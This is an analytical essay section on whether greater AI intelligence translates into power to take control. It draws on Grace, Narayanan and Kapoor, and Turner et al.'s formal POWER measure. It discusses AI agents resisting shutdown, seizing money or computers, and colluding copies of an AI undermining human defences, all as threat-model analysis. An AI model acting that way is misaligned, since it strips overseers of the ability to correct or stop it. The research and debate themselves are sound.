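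In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that AI's effects depend on power and that intelligence is the wrong thing to study. Because people use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own, they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between more capable AI and its effects on society, in which benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys the AI. "Deployment" has to include use inside the company that built the AI, since a model can do harm there before any customer sees it.

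Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These are predictions about ability, and intelligence would still be distinct from power if they turned out to be wrong. If AI became far more persuasive than any human, its influence would still depend on whom it could talk to and what those people controlled.

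*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) applies the distinction to human history by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people accumulated, and from banks, the internet and other means of coordination. Grace writes that human-level intelligence without these produced "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". The comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which MIRI and Bostrom use to support the danger premise, therefore reflects the abilities of societies more than those of individual minds.

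Grace doesn't think this makes AI harmless. She guesses that AI would be better than people at learning from existing knowledge and at coordinating. But Bob's power also depends on whether others employ him, pay him, listen to him or let him vote, and people may not do any of this for an AI. Even if they did, an AI twice as clever as any human wouldn't get technology twice as good. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it.

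This argument works best against a single AI that is somewhat more intelligent than a person. With many AIs, Grace thinks the outcome probably depends on how much thinking they do in total. AIs that together slightly surpass von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs equal to a million human civilizations probably could. The number of copies of a model that can run at once depends on how many chips are available, so even the amount of thinking depends partly on resources.

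### How much advantage intelligence gives

A defender of the danger premise argued earlier that IQ correlates only weakly with success because people hardly differ in intelligence. Grace disagrees, using chess as evidence. She puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 Elo points, and the gap between amateur and random play at perhaps 400 to 2,800. Computers played at amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach the world champion's level until 1997. If people differ this much, and the cleverest still don't run the world, other advantages must matter a lot.

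The lower range is a guess from an online forum, and chess may be unusual. Both sides in chess also start with the same pieces. Patel complains that our intuitions about power are shaped by games like Go and Diplomacy, which were designed to reward strategic reasoning. A grandmaster who started without a queen might well lose to a good club player, and in most struggles for power the sides start out at least that unequal.

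Some tasks also leave little room to improve on human performance. Tic-tac-toe is one, and Grace doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can. She expects more room in competitive tasks, where being slightly better than an opponent can decide the result. But this advantage can disappear when the opponent improves too. In one of her examples, incredible AI prosecutors face incredible AI defence lawyers, and trials turn out much as before.

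Grace finally applies the whole argument for AI risk to companies. A large company pursues goals, can do things far beyond any individual and acquires resources, but people don't generally expect companies to destroy humanity. Someone might object that companies consist of people, who restrain them. Grace replies that the argument about AI would then have to mention such restraints, so that it applied to AI and not to companies. Her comparison shows that superhuman capability and a tendency to acquire resources aren't enough to establish the danger premise, though it doesn't show that AI will be as easy to restrain as companies are.

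### A measure of the power of a position

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact definition of power, based on the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power because it helps with many goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power because most goals become harder to pursue.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent is in one state and chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents a goal. The power of a state is then

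$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *s* is the state the agent is in, which includes everything about its situation that matters for what it can do next.
- *R* is a reward function, and *R(s)* is the reward for being in state *s*.
- 𝒟 is a probability distribution over reward functions, which says how much weight each possible goal gets.
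- *γ* (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the agent values later rewards. At 0.9, each reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the same reward one step earlier.
- *V\*ᵣ(s, γ)*, written with *R* as a subscript in the formula, is the optimal value: the greatest total reward, with later rewards discounted, that any agent could expect to collect from *s* onwards.
- 𝔼 is the average over all the reward functions, weighted by 𝒟.

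The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent can't choose where it starts. The fraction in front turns the remaining total into an average reward per step.

Suppose every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent is in a state it can never leave, such as being switched off. With *γ* at 0.9, its total discounted reward is ten times the reward of that state. Subtracting the starting reward leaves nine times that reward, and multiplying by one ninth leaves the reward itself, which averages 0.5. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, it gets the higher of two random rewards, which averages two thirds. If it can choose among *n* such states, the average is *n*/(*n* + 1), so three states give 0.75 and nine give 0.9.

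The result depends on which goals we count. If the only goal is to be switched off, the switched-off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues deal with this by shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose one door leads only to being off, while another leads to a choice between states A and B. A goal that gives a reward of 1 for being off can be shuffled to give it for being in A or in B instead. The second door is better for two of these three goals. More generally, if one state offers a copy of all the useful options another offers, at least as many shuffled versions of a goal will rank the first state above the second as below it.

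Universal intelligence scores one agent across many environments, whereas POWER scores one position across many goals. POWER assumes that whoever occupies the position acts perfectly, so a novice and a genius in the same position have the same power.

The difference is easy to miss in an everyday definition of power. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a plainer account of the theory, quotes the philosopher Faridun Sattarov's description of power as a capacity, ability or potential "of a person or entity", which sounds like a trait of the person. But the paper's example of a powerful person is someone with a lot of money, and a thief could take the money without making its owner any less able.

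An older measure, empowerment, also describes positions. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes a fixed number of steps later. In a simple world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent could bring about. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary, and give examples in which empowerment rates two positions equally although one offers more control over the whole course of events.

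### Imperfect agents in good positions

No real AI acts perfectly, so strategic power must depend on competence as well as position. A simple example combines the two. One position offers three outcomes and another offers only one, and each outcome is worth an independent random amount between 0 and 1. A mediocre agent in the three-outcome position finds the best outcome 20 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random. It expects

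$$0.2\times 0.75+0.8\times 0.5=0.55$$

A perfect agent in the one-outcome position expects 0.50. The worse agent does better because it has something to choose from.

If an agent finds the best of *n* outcomes a fraction *c* of the time and otherwise picks at random, it expects

$$\frac12+c\cdot\frac{n-1}{2(n+1)}$$

| How often the agent finds the best outcome | One outcome | Two outcomes | Three outcomes | Ten outcomes |
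|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, except by luck | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 per cent | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Always | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The benefit of greater competence depends on how many outcomes an agent can choose from, and the benefit of more outcomes depends on its competence. Greater competence adds nothing in the column with one outcome, and more outcomes add nothing in the top row. An agent that finds the best of ten outcomes about 41 per cent of the time does as well as a perfect agent with two outcomes to choose from. We therefore can't work out from competence alone how well an agent will do, or even which of two agents will do better.

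In this example, a position that is better for one agent is better for every agent, so we could at least rank positions separately from agents. Turner and colleagues show in an appendix that this isn't always possible. Their first example is a lottery, which a perfect agent could win by choosing the right ticket, but it would be strange to say that an ordinary person has the power to win.

They then describe a world with an astronomical number of possible actions. Going left leads to two outcomes, both easy to find. Going right leads to three, but only one is easy to find, and each of the other two requires one specific action out of all those available. If rewards are random between 0 and 1, a perfect agent has more power on the right, where it expects a reward of 0.75, than on the left, where it expects 0.67. An agent that knows only the easy outcomes has more power on the left, because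 it also expects 0.67 there but only 0.50 on the right.

Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces perfect play with the best policy that a particular agent knows. This version depends on both the agent and its position. An AI can increase it by moving to a better position or by learning to use the one it has. A well-equipped laboratory, for example, might give an AI enormous power if it understood the equipment and hardly any if it didn't.

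### Opponents who respond

Strategic power also has to work against opposition, which the three-outcome example leaves out. Suppose an opponent can remove one outcome before a perfect agent chooses. If the opponent removes one at random, the agent chooses between two random outcomes and expects 0.67. If the opponent knows what the agent wants and removes its favourite, the agent gets the second best of three, which is 0.50 on average. If this opponent can remove two outcomes, the agent expects only 0.25, less than it would get by choosing at random without opposition.

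The agent and its options are the same in each case, so its power depends on how well the opponent understands it and how much the opponent can block. A government that doesn't know what an AI is trying to do resembles the opponent who removes outcomes at random, while one that has its own AI to study the first AI's plans may be closer to the informed opponent.

POWER can represent an opponent with fixed habits as part of the environment, but a real opponent may change its behaviour as the agent becomes stronger. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when agents that seek power will take it from others. Later experiments extended POWER to several agents in simple simulated worlds. At least in those worlds, agents whose final goals didn't conflict still tended to compete over useful positions. These results are a reason to expect conflict, but they don't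 show which side will win.

### Whether ability brings a better position

A defender of the danger premise can reply that even if a very capable AI starts with little, it will find ways to get money, computers and allies. The argument Grace criticises includes a gradual version of this reply, in which AI comes to control the future because its greater intelligence lets it acquire resources more easily than people do.

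Turner and colleagues support one part of the reply by proving that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In Pac-Man, for example, a dead player stays on the "game over" screen, while a living one can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most goals, even though few of them resemble the game's normal scoring. Turner and colleagues infer that agents that maximize their average reward would generally stop us from switching them off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner 2022) extends the theorems from perfect agents to a wide range of decision-making methods.

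But these theorems concern what an agent has reason to do with the actions open to it. Turner and colleagues write that their agents would resist being switched off "if physically possible", and we can't learn from the mathematics whether a particular AI will have that option. The more powerful position also isn't always worth seeking. In one of their examples, one move leads to a position with a POWER of 0.75 and another to one with 0.67, but the second move is better for two thirds of goals because the first would be a detour. Grace makes the practical version of this point when she says that taking over the universe might help her to find romance but would take an absurd amount of effort. She accepts that taking over might take less effort for an AI, and asks how much less.

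Grace also separates two assumptions in the idea that intelligence wins in the long run. One is that whoever has more control now will tend to have an even greater share of it later. The other is that whoever is more intelligent will end up with the greater share, even if an opponent starts with more of everything else. She knows of no good reason to believe either.

Some invented figures show what the second assumption requires. Suppose people start with more resources than an AI, and both sides' resources grow at a steady annual rate:

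| People's resources at the start, as a multiple of the AI's | Growth of the AI's resources | Growth of people's resources | Years until the AI draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 52 |
| 10 | 20% | 5% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 18% | 411 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 5% | Never |

In the first two rows, the AI's ability eventually puts it ahead, but a better start gets it there 35 years sooner. In the third, people use comparable AI to make their own resources grow almost as fast as the AI's. In the last, the AI still earns 20 per cent a year, but its owners keep four fifths of that, so it can make them rich without becoming rich itself. Grace thinks this arrangement is quite plausible, since companies don't have to pay an AI to get it to work.

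Steady growth may be the wrong model, because an AI that could steal money or take over other people's computers might gain a great deal at once, without decades of compound growth. But its success would depend on how well people had protected the money and computers, so the defender of the danger premise would still have to make assumptions about the AI's surroundings.

### People with comparable AI

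Grace argues that we should compare an AI agent with people who have AI tools, not with people who lack them. An art-making AI agent would be much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 using an image generator. If people always have tools about as capable as the agents, agents may never gain an overwhelming lead in the tasks that matter most.

Grace gives three reasons why an agent might still do better than a person with tools. There may be no equivalent tool, an agent can keep its final goal in view at every step, and it doesn't lose time passing work between a person and a machine. She thinks the lost time matters little for a large one-off decision, just as someone buying a house has time to fetch a calculator. But she expects agents to have substantial advantages in dealing quickly with people and in fast-changing strategic situations. A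 struggle for control could be such a situation, which weakens the reassurance that people with tools could compete. People would be safer if they could slow the struggle down, for example by requiring human approval for large payments.

Comparable AI must also work for the people who use it if it is to reduce the danger, and a measure of its intelligence can't show whether it does. A reply to Patel's essay describes a hypothetical case in which thousands of nearly identical copies of a highly capable AI work together towards their own goals. If the system a government uses for defence is another of those copies, the government has less protection than it thinks.

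Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outthink the world. Those AIs would gain their position largely because customers, investors and managers gave it to them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's millions of human-level AIs, which run much of the economy and its weapons, get their power in the same way. To take control, such systems might need less ability than a brilliant AI with no access to anything, just as the mediocre agent with three outcomes did better than the perfect agent with one.

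### What the danger premise has to add

Strategic power can still be an ability if we specify the position. Researchers could give several AIs the same budget, internet access and time, set them against similar opponents, and compare how often each one achieved its goals. The results would give each AI a value of *P* for that position, and we could then ask whether *P* rises with AI-design ability. But the ranking might change in another position, as it did when the perfect and the limited agent disagreed about whether to go left or right. To get a single value of *P* for all positions, someone would again have to choose weights, much as Legg and Hutter have to for environments.

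Once we separate ability from position, the danger premise becomes two claims:

1. An AI above some level of ability could take control if it held a certain position and faced certain opponents.
2. Some AI above that level will hold a position at least that good, against opponents no stronger than those.

A measure of intelligence can help only with the first claim. The second depends on what access developers give their systems, how well others protect their money and computers, how many copies run, and whether people have comparable AI on their side. The first claim is easier to defend at higher levels of ability, since a more capable AI can do more with a poor position, but even a very capable AI can't gain power if its position gives it no way to do so.

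If the growth premise holds, an AI would already have part of the position it needs for strategic power. It can't improve AI without computers, and a developer that relies on it for research will probably also give it access to code and to the staff who read its reports. During an intelligence explosion, an AI would therefore have more resources and access than one that only answers questions in isolation. Whether it could go on to take control of a government would depend on what else it could reach, and on whether the people watching it could stop it in time.
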